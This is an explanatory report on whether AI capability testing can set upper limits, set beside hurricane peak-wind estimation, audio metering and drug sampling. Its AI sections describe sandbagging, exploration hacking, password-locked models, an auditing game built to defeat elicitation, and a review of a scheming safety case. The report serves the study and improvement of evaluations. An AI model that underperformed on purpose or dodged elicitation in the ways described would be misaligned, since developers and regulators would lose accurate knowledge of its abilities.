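Descriptions of the setup were even less complete. Among papers with full text that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, 21% stated whether reasoning was switched on. Among those that tested a model able to use tools, about 6% reported whether it had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers disclosed every setting that applied to their model. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of all abstracts presented their conclusions as findings about "AI" or language models in general.

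The audit measured how far the tested models were from the frontier, not whether the papers' conclusions were wrong. A newer model with better tools may also fail a task that GPT-4o failed, and only a new test would show whether it does. But if a paper reports a failure without naming the model version, the date, the tools and the reasoning setting, readers can't judge whether the failure still holds.

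## Can testing establish an upper limit on what a system can do?

A single success proves that a system can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong setup. In the notation from the start, a test measures C(t, s) at one moment under one setup, while an upper limit is a claim about every setup within the budget and every moment in the period. Testers can't try every combination, so they need an argument that the untried ones would not have produced a better result.

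Suppose a model has failed its developer's hacking tests, and the developer wants to conclude that no customer could use it to break into a well-defended company network before the next round. The conclusion follows if four premises hold:

1. The tasks cover the capability, so a model that could break into such a network would have passed some of them.
2. The testers' elicitation was at least as strong as any customer's will be.
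3. The model did not hold back, or the testers trained it on the tasks in a way that would have overcome this.
4. Nothing relevant changes before the next test.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper limits as long as they infer capability from observed behaviour. They think more thorough testing would not help, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out everything a model can do. A narrower claim is easier to defend. If testers are better at elicitation than a particular group of people, they may be able to set an upper limit on what that group could do with a particular model while its tools and surroundings stay the same. Barnett and Thiergart accept something close to this for deliberate misuse, at least in principle, so much of the disagreement is about how often these conditions hold in practice.

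### Tasks that stand in for the real danger

Testers can rarely run the dangerous task itself, so they use substitutes, which may be too narrow. Google DeepMind faced this objection to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The company had argued that its model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes a counter-case, which argues that the tests of the model's awareness of its own situation covered too little and that the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested. It adds that DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. Drawing on experience in safety-critical industries, the reviewers concluded that behavioural tests alone cannot give enough assurance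 for a high-stakes release.

A developer can argue for an upper limit by testing the easier steps that a dangerous task requires. A model that can't find any weakness in a simple network is unlikely to break into a hardened one. This works if the step is necessary and the model fails it by a wide margin. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that fails narrowly might pick up the missing skill from information it finds while working. An attacker might also find a route that avoids the step.

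Scoring can also hide capability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) builds a formal theory on Barnett and Thiergart's argument and attributes the limit on what a test can certify to the evaluator. If a grader can't tell a brilliant attack plan from a competent one and gives both the same mark, the difference won't appear in the scores, however hard the testers push the model. A strong model can also produce exactly the answers that the grader expects from a weaker one. According to the theory, only a more discerning evaluator can raise the limit.

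Even with perfect tasks and a perfect grader, a model that fails every attempt in a test might still succeed on rare occasions. If a model fails all of n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 3 ÷ n. After 100 failures, the true rate could still be 3%, and an attacker who made 100 attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures. With 100 million tokens per attempt, the budget AISI used for its simulated network attack, those attempts would use 300 billion tokens.

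According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a laboratory can calculate a harm rate above which a clean result on a benchmark of feasible size is real evidence of safety, and can state the strength of that evidence in advance. Below that rate, no benchmark of feasible size is enough, and the paper recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence.

### Testers against attackers

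Whether the elicitation was strong enough depends on who might use the model. Barnett and Thiergart's main example is GPT-4 Turbo. It exploited few of the flaws in a security benchmark at first, but later exploited all of them with a better harness and several attempts. The first testers could not have known how many more flaws the model was able to exploit.

A developer worried about misuse only needs to elicit more from its model than the people it is worried about could, even if better elicitation is possible. Unlike a lone criminal with an ordinary account, its testers can use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, fine-tune it on dangerous tasks and spend months learning how it fails. The developer can also directly compare its testers' skills, time and money with those of likely misusers. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes malicious users in these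 terms, by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computation they can afford.

Testers compare less favourably with stronger attackers. Attackers can also fine-tune the model if they steal the weights or the developer publishes them. A government with its own specialists might outdo the testers, who can't easily find out how good those specialists are. Attackers may also think of a kind of attack the testers never considered. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that evaluations were missing important threats or failing to elicit what models could do.

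When an AI system acts on its own, there is no human attacker to compare the testers with. A system with its own aims might use its abilities better than any tester could get it to. An upper limit on what it could do therefore depends much more on the premise that it did not hold back during testing.

### Why fine-tuning is stronger evidence than prompting

Better prompts and tools help a model that is trying to succeed, but a model that underperforms on purpose (sandbagging) can do so whatever the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights to make success on the training tasks more likely, whatever caused the earlier failures. If the model has the skill but follows a simple habit of not showing it, fine-tuning on a few examples may remove the habit, as it can remove refusals.

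This reasoning requires the model to hold back on the training tasks as well as the test tasks. Suppose a developer has 12 dangerous tasks and picks six at random for training. If the model holds back on only one of the 12, there is a 50% chance that the training set leaves that task out, so training never touches the behaviour. Training on all 12 would avoid this, but the model might learn the answers to those tasks, and its score would then be a poor guide to its performance on new ones.

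The training must also reward better performance than the model already shows. Human demonstrations do this for skills that people have, but they could make a model worse at a task where its best strategy is one no person would use. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can demonstrate an attack that humans haven't discovered. A model might also recognise that it did not write the demonstrations, and go back to underperforming when it produces its own text.

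Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to score results, so it could in principle bring out superhuman skill. But it can reinforce only what the model tries, so a model that never attempts its best strategy gets no reward for it, a failure known as exploration hacking. Overseers can tell the model which strategy to try and check that it does, which works as long as they can think of the strategy themselves.

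Fine-tuning therefore gives the best evidence when people can demonstrate the skill and the tasks are similar to those in the training set. Barnett and Thiergart's objection still applies to abilities beyond those of human experts.

### Models trained to hide a known ability

Researchers can check elicitation methods on models whose hidden ability they know about. They train a capable model to do badly unless the prompt contains a secret password, then ask whether someone without the password can recover the ability. The share recovered is

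(score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (score with the password − locked score).

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), an early study of this kind, found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered high performance, even when the demonstrations came from a restricted subject area. Reinforcement learning often did too, but was somewhat less reliable.

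*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment in which one team actively tried to defeat another team's elicitation. The first team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless given a password. The second team had 160 person-hours to investigate the models without training them, then another 80 with training allowed. Both underperforming models were based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model. One, called Cedar, underperformed on many tests, and the other, Oak, only on Intercode CTF, a set of hacking exercises.

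| Method | Cedar | Oak |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Smaller gains than some honest models | Larger gains, but not clearly separate from honest models |
| Training on one worked example from the same test | Above the score with the password | About 35 points higher, where the password added 13 |
| Training on an example from a different test | Large gains in most cases | Almost no gain |
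| Training not to refuse harmful requests | No gain | No gain |

The prompts included worked examples and 16 other instructions, some of them irrelevant, such as Bible verses. The training that succeeded used many repetitions of a single transcript of a stronger model solving a problem. Training against refusals had worked on locked models in earlier studies, but here it mostly lowered the scores.

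Oak shows why the choice of training tasks matters. Training on a single example from a set of reasoning problems raised its score on those problems by 7 points but did not improve its hacking. The investigators also missed Oak's hidden ability during the game because they had no time to set up training on tasks that involve tools. Taylor and colleagues established only afterwards that this training would have worked. An elicitation method doesn't support an upper limit if the testers don't use it.

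By the formula above, training recovered about 270% of what Oak was hiding. The extra gain may be new learning, since the same kind of training also raised two honest models by 10 points on one test each. Part of it could be luck, because the investigators kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test itself. The password also may not have unlocked all of Oak's ability. In any case, the score with the password is a level the model can certainly reach, not a true ceiling, so even these experiments check elicitation against a lower bound.

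Two later studies look for the hidden ability in the model's internal activity. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tests five kinds of underperforming model, including one trained by reinforcement learning to do badly whenever it detected signs of an evaluation. The method learns the difference between honest and sandbagging activity from about 40 pairs of examples and, according to the paper, works as well as fine-tuning. The hardest case was a model that had also been trained to scramble its internal activity when the password is missing.

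For password-locked models, though, that method takes its honest examples from runs with the password. As *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out, an evaluator who knows the password does not need elicitation. That study instead writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue, which recovers part of the ability. It then uses the resulting activity as a stand-in for honest behaviour.

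Results from locked models may be too optimistic. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password lock may be easier to break than sandbagging that comes from a model's own goals or reasoning. Their tests also had clear right answers, which makes it easy to write a good demonstration. An ordinary model may fail because its harness loses information or because nobody has found the right approach. Breaking a lock is little evidence of how well testers would solve those problems.

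### How long a limit lasts

An upper limit that was correct on the day of the test can become too low when a better harness appears or someone publishes a useful trick, as in the NanoGPT contest. A model that learns while it works can also gain skills during use. A limit is therefore easiest to defend when it has a stated expiry date and applies to a model that stays on the developer's own servers with a fixed set of tools.

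### When to stop eliciting

In practice, testers stop when further effort no longer raises the score. McFadyen and colleagues used a simple measure of this for token budgets:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2.

Their cut-off of 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens equals a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling. On 100 tasks with five attempts each, 0.3 points is one or two successes in 500 attempts, so chance alone can determine whether a curve falls above or below the cut-off.

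A curve can level off for different reasons. On AISI's simulated network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have levelled off because it was too weak to get further, and Claude Mythos Preview because it was already completing most of the steps. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a report on a joint testing exercise, describes a model that regularly ran out of tokens on a set of hacking challenges, yet hardly improved its score with a much larger budget. The report suggests that the model was using its tokens unproductively. That may reflect the model's limits, or a harness that gave it no way to detect that it was stuck.

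The harness can also end attempts before the tokens run out. McFadyen and colleagues' harness stopped an attempt after three equivalent answers in a row. When models received no feedback, this rule ended at least 92% of attempts on four of the five benchmarks. A higher token cap could not have changed those attempts, but a harness that prompted the model to try a new approach might have.

A plateau can be misleading. In an invented example, testers give a model 100 hacking tasks and two harnesses. Harness A deletes the oldest messages when the record gets too long, so the model forgets which routes it has tried and repeats them. Harness B lets the model keep a file of notes.

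| Tokens per task | Tasks solved, harness A | Tasks solved, harness B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 41 | 36 |
| 3 million | 52 | 51 |
| 10 million | 55 | 64 |
| 30 million | 55 | 72 |
| 100 million | 55 | 75 |

Under harness A the curve is flat from 10 million tokens, and a tester who had only that harness might report a limit of 55. Harness B looks worse at first because the model uses tokens to write notes, so a tester who compared the two at 1 million tokens would have chosen the wrong one. Harness B's curve is still rising slightly at 100 million, so 75 is also a lower bound. Testers who read the transcripts of failed runs under harness A would have seen the model repeating itself. They can sort such failures into those that a better setup would fix and those that persist after an honest attempt to fix them, and only the second kind supports a limit.

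Agreement between independent teams is better evidence of a limit than one team's plateau, provided they compare individual tasks as well as scores. Suppose two teams each get a model to solve 40 of 100 tasks. If 32 of these are the same, the second team found 80% of the tasks the first had shown to be solvable. It probably found about 80% of all the solvable tasks, which puts the total near 50. If only 20 are the same, the estimate is 80, even though the two scores are still equal. This calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all solvable tasks are equally easy. Teams usually share tools and ideas, and some tasks are easier than others, so the overlap tends to be too large and the estimate too low.

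AISI and Irregular came close to such a check when they separately studied larger budgets. AISI limited tokens and Irregular limited turns, and both found that newer models gained more from a larger budget. Their agreement supports that pattern but doesn't establish a ceiling, because scores were still rising.

Checklists help testers avoid overlooking a step and stopping too early. AISI's checklist includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, fixing glaring failures, making sure the model has suitable tools and trying every prompting technique that could help. Researchers also report what didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it. Readers of these records can see which methods the testers tried before stopping.

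A long search for a better setup can produce one that overfits the test questions. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government bodies in nine countries and the EU, recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets: two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning the setup, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score only. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, that leaves perhaps 25 for the final score. If the model solves about half of them, the standard error is 10 points, far too large for a precise limit. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a large benchmark can reserve a bigger share for the final test.

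AISI's statistical tool for ending tests early stops a test when the estimated score is precise enough, but a poor harness can produce a precise score that understates what the system can do. For elicitation, AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets". It would find these by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve are still getting harder as the token budget grows. A model that fails with less than the minimum budget might only have run out of tokens. Testers who used a larger budget could rule out that explanation for their harness, but they would still have to try other harnesses.

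## How do meteorologists estimate a hurricane's peak between measurements?

Instruments record only a small part of each hurricane, and the strongest wind usually blows somewhere else or at another time. Specialists therefore reconstruct each storm's history after it ends. Researchers have also measured what a typical flight misses by flying virtual aircraft through simulated storms, and AI developers could adapt that experiment.

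### The wind that defines a hurricane's strength

A hurricane's official intensity is the highest one-minute average wind speed anywhere in the storm, at a height of 10 metres with nothing blocking the wind. Meteorologists give it in knots (one knot is about 1.15 mph). Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, reached 190 mph, or about 165 knots, according to The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026).

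A hurricane's strongest winds blow in the eyewall, the ring of thunderstorms around the calm centre. Wind speed varies around that ring and from minute to minute, so an instrument can miss the peak by measuring at the wrong time or in the wrong place. Measuring at the wrong time corresponds to the timing gap in AI testing, while measuring in the wrong place is more like the elicitation gap, because the stronger wind was blowing elsewhere at that moment.

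Satellites observe every storm, but they measure its wind indirectly. In the Dvorak technique, analysts estimate the wind from the pattern of the clouds. Satellite radars called scatterometers measure the roughness of the sea, which also indicates the wind, but they pass over a storm only about once every day or two and work poorly in the strongest hurricanes. Ships steer away from hurricanes, and buoys and coastal weather stations tend to fail in them.

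Reconnaissance aircraft fly into the storm and measure the wind at flight level. They also drop instruments that report the wind on the way down, and carry a microwave radiometer that estimates the wind at the sea surface directly below. *Evaluation of Hurricane Wind Speed Analyses in a Simulation of Hurricane Earl* (Soukup and Marks, 2017) describes the usual route as a "figure four", which is two straight passes through the centre at right angles, joined by a connecting leg. The aircraft crosses the ring of strongest wind four times. In the paper's simulated storm, the ring had a radius of about 39 km, so neighbouring crossings would be about 61 km apart along it. The radiometer records only a thin line at each crossing and misses any patch of stronger wind in between.

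### How specialists draw up a best track

The US National Hurricane Center publishes intensity estimates while a storm is active and afterwards compiles the best track, the storm's official history. Landsea and Franklin (2013) explain in *How 'Good' are the Best Tracks?* that one specialist goes through all the data and writes a draft, which the other specialists and the center's senior staff then review. The best track gives the storm's position, central pressure, size and intensity every six hours, with wind speed rounded to the nearest 5 knots.

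The specialist has more information than the forecaster on duty had, because some satellite data arrive late, a few only after the storm has ended, and the specialist can also see what the storm did next. One common correction follows what forecasters call the "sunrise surprise", when the first daylight images show the storm's centre far from where they had placed it overnight. The specialist can then move the overnight positions. When the data conflict, as they often do, the specialist weighs them using experience instead of a formula.

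Specialists also deliberately smooth the record. They record one value every six hours and usually leave out rises and falls that last less than about a day, because each value is supposed to represent the six hours around it. This keeps a freak reading from distorting the record, but it also lowers a real peak that lasts only a few hours, as a moving average does with a model's test scores.

For storms from 1851 to 1935 and since 1991, the record includes extra entries for landfalls and peak intensities that occurred between the regular six-hourly entries. Landfall entries are not smoothed, because a storm's centre crosses the coast at a specific place and time. Before 1956, analysts estimated intensity only once or twice a day. Researchers interpolated the other values when they built the database in the early 1980s, so many of the six-hourly values for older storms were not analysed separately.

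### How large the errors are

Only about 30% of the Atlantic entries had aircraft data, and specialists relied mainly on satellites for the rest. Flights typically covered storms within 500 nautical miles of landfall and west of 52.5°W, a line slightly east of the Caribbean. Even so, the Atlantic was the only part of the world with routine flights.

In 2010, Landsea and Franklin asked the center's specialists how large the average error in their own best tracks was. The answers for intensity, in knots, were:

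| Type of storm | Satellites only | Satellites and aircraft | US landfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical storms | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Major hurricanes (categories 3 to 5) | 14 | 11 | 10 |

The figures for category 1 and 2 hurricanes were close to those for tropical storms. All the figures are averages of the opinions of eleven people, some of whom had been making best tracks for only a year or two. Landsea and Franklin call the results "ball-park" estimates.

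In *Uncertainty of tropical cyclone best-track information*, Torn and Snyder (2012) independently compared satellite estimates from 2000 to 2009 with aircraft data and found similar errors. Landsea and Franklin report those errors as about 10 knots for tropical storms and 12 for hurricanes. But Torn and Snyder treated the aircraft data as the truth, so their comparison can't reveal a peak that the aircraft also missed.

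Torn and Snyder also found that disagreement between satellite estimates predicted how wrong they were when the estimates came from both the Dvorak technique and microwave instruments, but not when they all came from the Dvorak technique. Two analysts who use the same technique can agree closely and both be wrong, as can two AI testing teams that use the same harness.

You can't tell from an average error of 11 knots whether the official peaks are too high or too low. Errors largely cancel out over many storms if they are equally common in both directions. But missing the strongest wind always lowers the reading, so errors from this cause don't cancel out.

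### Virtual aircraft in a simulated hurricane

Nobody knows the true peak wind of a real storm, so researchers can't directly measure how much a flight misses. Uhlhorn and Nolan (2012), in *Observational Undersampling in Tropical Cyclones and Implications for Estimated Intensity*, instead used a detailed computer simulation of Hurricane Isabel (2003), which gives the wind everywhere at every moment. They sent a virtual aircraft with a simulated radiometer through the simulated storm on a figure-four route and compared the highest reading from each flight with the highest one-minute wind in the simulation.

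On average, the highest reading was 8.5% too low, give or take 1.5%. If the true peak is 140 knots, a typical flight would record about 128. To correct for this, an analyst has to raise the reading by 9.3%, because the 8.5% is a percentage of the true peak. Uhlhorn and Nolan conclude that the National Hurricane Center is right to assume that the true peak is usually somewhat above the highest reading from a single flight.

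Averaging the wind over ten minutes, as some forecast centres do, reduced the shortfall to only 1.5%, give or take 1.7%. The ten-minute maximum covers a larger area, so an aircraft is much more likely to cross it. AI testers face a similar choice of definition, since a success rate averaged over many runs is easier to measure accurately than the best result a model could ever produce.

Nolan, Zhang and Uhlhorn (2014), in *On the limits of measuring the maximum wind speeds in hurricanes*, tested fixed instruments instead of aircraft by placing a dense field of virtual wind gauges in the path of a simulated hurricane and recording the wind every ten seconds. A single perfect gauge hit directly by the right side of the eyewall still read 10% to 20% below the peak. Three to five such gauges together read 5% to 10% below it. If analysts knew the average shortfall exactly and corrected for it,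 they would still be off by 3% to 5%, because each storm passes over the gauges differently.

Isabel was also an easy case, because the simulated storm was intense, symmetrical and steady during the flights. Soukup and Marks tested what happens when a storm changes during a flight, using simplified maps of the wind in a simulated Hurricane Earl. The maps included only the average wind around the centre and a few broad variations. For one hour in a steady eight-hour period, the simplest map put the peak at 62 metres per second when the simulation had 67, an underestimate of 7%. During a period of rapid change, maps drawn from simulated flight data showed only the storm's average structure over the flight. A long AI test has the same weakness if the developer updates the model partway through, because the score then describes a mixture of versions.

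### Corrections by size and strength

Klotz and Nolan repeated the virtual flights in five simulated hurricanes at different stages of their lives. Their paper, *SFMR Surface Wind Undersampling over the Tropical Cyclone Life Cycle* (2019), found that the shortfall depends heavily on the kind of storm. The measured peak needs almost no correction in an intense hurricane with a small ring of strongest wind, but it needs a correction of 16% to 19% in a tropical storm with a large ring. In a compact, intense hurricane, the wind is nearly as strong all the way round the ring, so an aircraft finds something close to the maximum wherever it crosses. In a large, lopsided storm, the strongest wind may be far from all four crossings.

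The paper provides a table of corrections by ring size and highest radiometer reading. An earlier version, in guidance that the National Hurricane Center accepted as final in September 2017, groups storms by category. Nolan (2017), in *Guidance on Observational Undersampling over the Tropical Cyclone Lifecycle*, gives these increases for the highest reading from one complete figure four:

| Radius of strongest wind | Tropical storm | Category 1–2 | Category 3–5 |
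|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 nautical miles | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 15 to 30 nautical miles | 15% | 9% | 5% |
| Over 30 nautical miles | 19% | 11% | 8% |

The corrections would raise a reading of 50 knots in a large tropical storm to about 60, and a reading of 120 knots in a small major hurricane to about 122. They are meant to estimate the best-track value, which Nolan defines as the average of the peak wind over about six hours, so even a perfect correction would give a figure below the wind speed in the single strongest minute.

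Some of the table's values rest on very little data. In a March 2017 progress report, Nolan listed the number of samples behind each preliminary figure, with 51 for large tropical storms, 7 for small ones, and none for large major hurricanes. Nolan marked the 8% for large major hurricanes as an estimate, and the same figure appears in the September table.

The March report also tested whether a second flight would help. The virtual aircraft flew another figure four immediately after the first, rotated so that it crossed the ring at different points. Doubling the flying reduced the average shortfall by only about a fifth in one simulated storm (from 11.4% to 9.1%) and a tenth in another (from 16.0% to 14.4%).

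AOML, a research laboratory of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), objected to the Isabel study, arguing that such simulations depend heavily on how researchers tune them and can't reproduce turbulence. It also argued that Doppler radar on NOAA's research aircraft would probably catch small areas of strong wind that the radiometer misses. The radar argument applied to few flights, because only two aircraft carried that radar and ten others flew the vast majority of missions, according to Landsea and Franklin. The turbulence argument is harder to answer, although turbulence would probably create more small peaks for an aircraft to miss.

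AOML also suggested observing and predicting the average wind, instead of the one-minute peak, as the measure of intensity. Existing instruments measure the average well. But engineers use the best tracks to set building codes, and a building has to withstand the strongest wind that hits it, so engineers would still have to estimate the peak from the average.

In March 2018, Nolan reported that the National Hurricane Center had not yet decided whether to use the corrections routinely. Klotz and Nolan (2018), in *Guidance on Tropical Cyclone Peak Wind Speed Undersampling from Aircraft and Satellite*, described a comparison of corrected readings with the official best tracks for 2017. This is a fairly weak test because the best tracks depend partly on the same readings, and the specialists who draw up the tracks already allow for missed winds.

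### Hiding most of a real storm's record

Researchers can also measure the shortfall using records of real storms instead of simulations. In *On the Maximum Observed Wind Speed in a Randomly Sampled Hurricane*, Solow (2010) wanted to know how much the sparse records of early hurricanes understate their strength. He took storms with good records and compared the highest wind in just a few observations of each storm with its recorded peak.

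Solow's model assumes that a storm's wind rises from a starting speed y₀ to its peak in a straight line and then falls back in another. The storm then spends equal time in every equal band of wind speed, so an observer who looks at a random moment is equally likely to see any speed between y₀ and the peak. With n random looks,

average highest reading = y₀ + (peak − y₀) × n ÷ (n + 1).

If y₀ is small, an analyst can estimate the peak by multiplying the highest of n readings by (n + 1) ÷ n. The factor is 1.5 for two readings and 1.1 for ten.

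Solow tested this on the record of Hurricane Andrew from 1992, which has 39 values at six-hour intervals and a peak of 150 knots. He picked between two and ten random moments from the record, repeating the draw 10,000 times for each number of moments. With two readings, the highest was on average more than 50 knots below the peak, and with ten it was still almost 20 knots below. After the correction, the average error was about 3 knots.

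He then tried three observations of each of several storms. The table gives the average errors in knots, and negative numbers are underestimates.

| Hurricane | Recorded peak | Error of the highest reading | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew (1992) | 150 | −39.9 | −2.9 |
| Gilbert (1988) | 160 | −36.1 | +5.2 |
| Gloria (1985) | 125 | −37.5 | −8.3 |
| Hugo (1989) | 160 | −30.4 | +12.9 |
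| Opal (1995) | 130 | −42.5 | −13.3 |
| Dean (1989) | 90 | −10.6 | +15.9 |

For five of the six storms, the corrected estimate was within about 10% of the recorded peak. For Dean, it was 18% too high, and the uncorrected reading was closer. Dean's wind stayed just below its peak for a long time, so three random readings usually came near the maximum and needed little correction.

The shortcut's accuracy for Andrew was also partly luck. Solow took y₀ to be 35 knots, and with that value his full formula gives a peak of about 135 knots from Andrew's average reading of 110.1. That is 15 knots too low, because Andrew spent more of its life at low wind speeds than the model assumes. The shortcut ignores y₀, which raises the estimate by about 12 knots and cancels most of that error.

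### The same experiment with AI models

AI researchers could run Solow's experiment on any thoroughly tested model. They would hide most of the results and compare the highest remaining score with the highest score in the full set. Repeating this with different results hidden would show the typical shortfall and how much it varies.

Suppose a training run has eight saved checkpoints with scores of 40, 48, 57, 66, 74, 80, 77 and 72. If testers examined two of them at random, their highest score would average 72.9, about 7 points below the peak of 80. The average shortfall would be 3.9 points with three checkpoints and 2.4 with four. Real testers follow a schedule, so the experiment should use the same one, just as the virtual aircraft followed the real route. A developer that tested only the fourth and eighth checkpoints would report a peak of 72, which is 8 points too low.

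Solow's correction would fail here because, for two tests, it would turn 72.9 into 109 on a scale that ends at 100. The checkpoints' scores cluster near the top, as Dean's winds did. AI researchers would have to derive their own corrections from AI results.

Much of the data for small models already exists. Heineman and colleagues' 3,200 scored checkpoints would allow thousands of such trials without new tests. For agents, we mostly lack data about setups. For example, if we hide GPT-6 Astra's six runs with the Provider Adapter harness, its observed maximum on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games falls 37 points, from 99.9% to 62.7%. With similar results for many models and tasks, researchers could produce a table of corrections like the one for hurricanes. It would replace a storm's size and strength with features that testers can see at the time, such as whether the score was still rising when the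 tokens ran out.

The highest score in the full set is probably partly luck, so researchers should retest the checkpoint or setup that produced it before calculating the shortfall.

A harder problem is that nobody knows a model's true peak, even after full testing. Uhlhorn and Nolan could look up the strongest wind anywhere in the simulation, including places where no aircraft flew, but AI researchers know only the best result from the setups someone has tried. The experiment can therefore set only a minimum for the elicitation gap, though it can measure the timing gap well if the developer has tested every checkpoint. Solow's experiment had a similar limit, because he treated a smoothed best track as the truth.

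Corrections for AI would also go out of date. The next hurricane will obey the same physics as Isabel, so a correction from a good simulation should still apply, but changes in AI models affect the size of the shortfall. AISI found that newer models generally gain more from large token budgets, so a correction based on models from 2025 would probably be too small for models from 2026. Researchers could check for this by deriving corrections from older models and applying them to the newest fully tested model. If the corrections were consistently too small, developers would need to add a further margin.

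AI researchers have an advantage over meteorologists because they can retest a saved model when they doubt a correction. Meteorologists can't measure Hurricane Isabel again, so they can only improve their simulation of it.

Meteorologists can calculate a hurricane's maximum potential intensity, the highest wind speed that its surroundings can support. Physics Today's *How strong can a hurricane get?* explains the formula, which depends on the temperature of the ocean surface, the temperature at the cloud tops, and how quickly heat moves from the ocean into the air. If an analyst's corrected wind speed is far above that limit, the analyst has reason to suspect the correction. AI researchers have no such formula for calculating a model's highest possible score from its size and training data, so they can check a corrected score only against other test results.

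## How do other sciences handle peaks that fall between measurements?

Meteorologists can correct a hurricane's highest reading because they can simulate the storm and see what an aircraft misses. Audio engineers, drug researchers, hydrologists and palaeontologists also estimate peaks or end points that nobody observed, using other knowledge such as how fast a sound wave can change or how the body absorbs a drug. These methods would work for AI only where testers have equivalent knowledge about capability.

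### Digital audio

A digital recording stores the height of a sound wave at regular instants, often 48,000 times a second. The wave's crest usually falls between two samples, so a meter that shows the largest sample reads too low. The recording can overload equipment later in the chain even though the meter showed no problem.

A pure tone at a quarter of the sampling rate gets four samples per cycle. Suppose its crest has a height of 1. In the worst case, two samples fall equally far on either side of the crest, and every sample is either 0.71 or −0.71. The meter then reads 29% too low, which is 3 decibels (dB) on the logarithmic scale that engineers use.

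The standard remedy is the true-peak meter, which the United Nations telecommunications agency describes in its recommendation BS.1770 (ITU, 2023). The meter calculates four new points for every stored sample, each a weighted sum of 12 neighbouring samples. With one set of weights that ITU lists, the highest new point for the tone above is about 1.005, very close to the true crest.

This calculation can recover a peak that falls between samples because the recording contains no frequency above half the sampling rate. Engineers ensure this by filtering out higher frequencies before sampling. The wave therefore can't rise and fall undetected between two samples, and the samples determine its course between them.

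The same limit gives the largest possible error. If f is the highest frequency, as a fraction of the original sampling rate, and the meter uses n points per original sample, the worst under-reading is

−20 × log₁₀(cos(πf ÷ n)) dB.

With f = 0.5 and n = 4, the error is about 0.7 dB, or 7.6% of the crest. Doubling n to 8 halves the spacing and reduces the error to about 0.17 dB, or 1.9%, which is a quarter of its previous size. Halving the time between two AI tests reduces the error for a smooth peak between them by the same factor.

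If AI capability had a speed limit of this kind, monthly tests might be enough. Suppose capability could swing 10 points above and below its average, but each full cycle took at least 240 days. By the same formula, the best monthly score would be at most 0.8 points below the peak, even without any recalculated points.

But AI capability can jump overnight, and nobody can filter out its fast changes before a test. Smoothing the scores afterwards can't remove a jump that happened between tests. The audio method also needs almost exact samples on both sides of the peak. Test scores can be wrong by several points, and with monthly tests the six samples needed after the peak would take half a year to collect.

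### Drug trials

After someone swallows a tablet, the concentration of the drug in their blood rises while the gut absorbs it and falls as the body removes it. The simplest model treats the body as a single compartment. If the absorption rate is 1.5 per hour and the elimination rate is 0.2 per hour, the concentration after t hours is

C(t) = A × (e^(−0.2t) − e^(−1.5t)),

where A depends on the dose and the size of the compartment. The peak comes after ln(1.5 ÷ 0.2) ÷ (1.5 − 0.2) hours, or about 1.55. If the true peak is 100 units, blood samples at 0.5, 3 and 6 hours will contain 68, 85 and 47 units. The highest is 15% too low. Extra samples at 1 and 2 hours would reduce the shortfall to about 2%.

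A researcher who trusts the formula doesn't need the extra samples, because the three readings are enough to solve for the two rates and A. The resulting curve peaks at 100. If one reading is wrong by 10%, the calculated peak will be wrong by about 2% to 9%, depending on which reading it is.

When some patients can give only one or two blood samples, researchers fit a single model to all the patients, which estimates the typical absorption and elimination rates and how much they vary between people. If different patients give blood at different times, their samples together cover the whole curve. For a patient with samples only at 3 and 6 hours, the readings mainly determine the elimination rate, and the model estimates the absorption rate from the other patients. This works best when the patient resembles them. If the patient absorbs the drug half as fast as the model assumes, the estimated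 peak will be about 8% too high.

Regulators rely less on fitted curves when a company wants to show that a generic tablet delivers a drug the same way as the original. They compare peaks that the company measured, so the timing of the samples matters. BEBAC (2024), a Vienna consultancy, says in a lecture that it is "unlikely that one is able to observe" the true peak in every subject.

FDA's *M13A Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024), non-binding guidance from the US drug regulator, recommends frequent samples around the expected time of the peak. For a drug that the gut absorbs quickly, it suggests a first sample 5 to 15 minutes after the dose, then perhaps two to five more within the first hour. It also recommends recording the exact time of every sample. If a subject's highest reading is the first one after the dose, the real peak may have come earlier.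 In that case, the guidance recommends that the company discuss whether this affects its conclusions, for example by repeating the analysis without the affected subjects.

A poor schedule can also distort a comparison between two products. Suppose the gut absorbs a generic tablet twice as fast as the original in the example above. The generic's true peak is 12% higher, but with samples at 0.5, 3 and 6 hours, its highest reading is 18% higher, because the schedule misses less of the faster tablet's peak. That reading is also the first after the dose, so FDA's rule would flag it.

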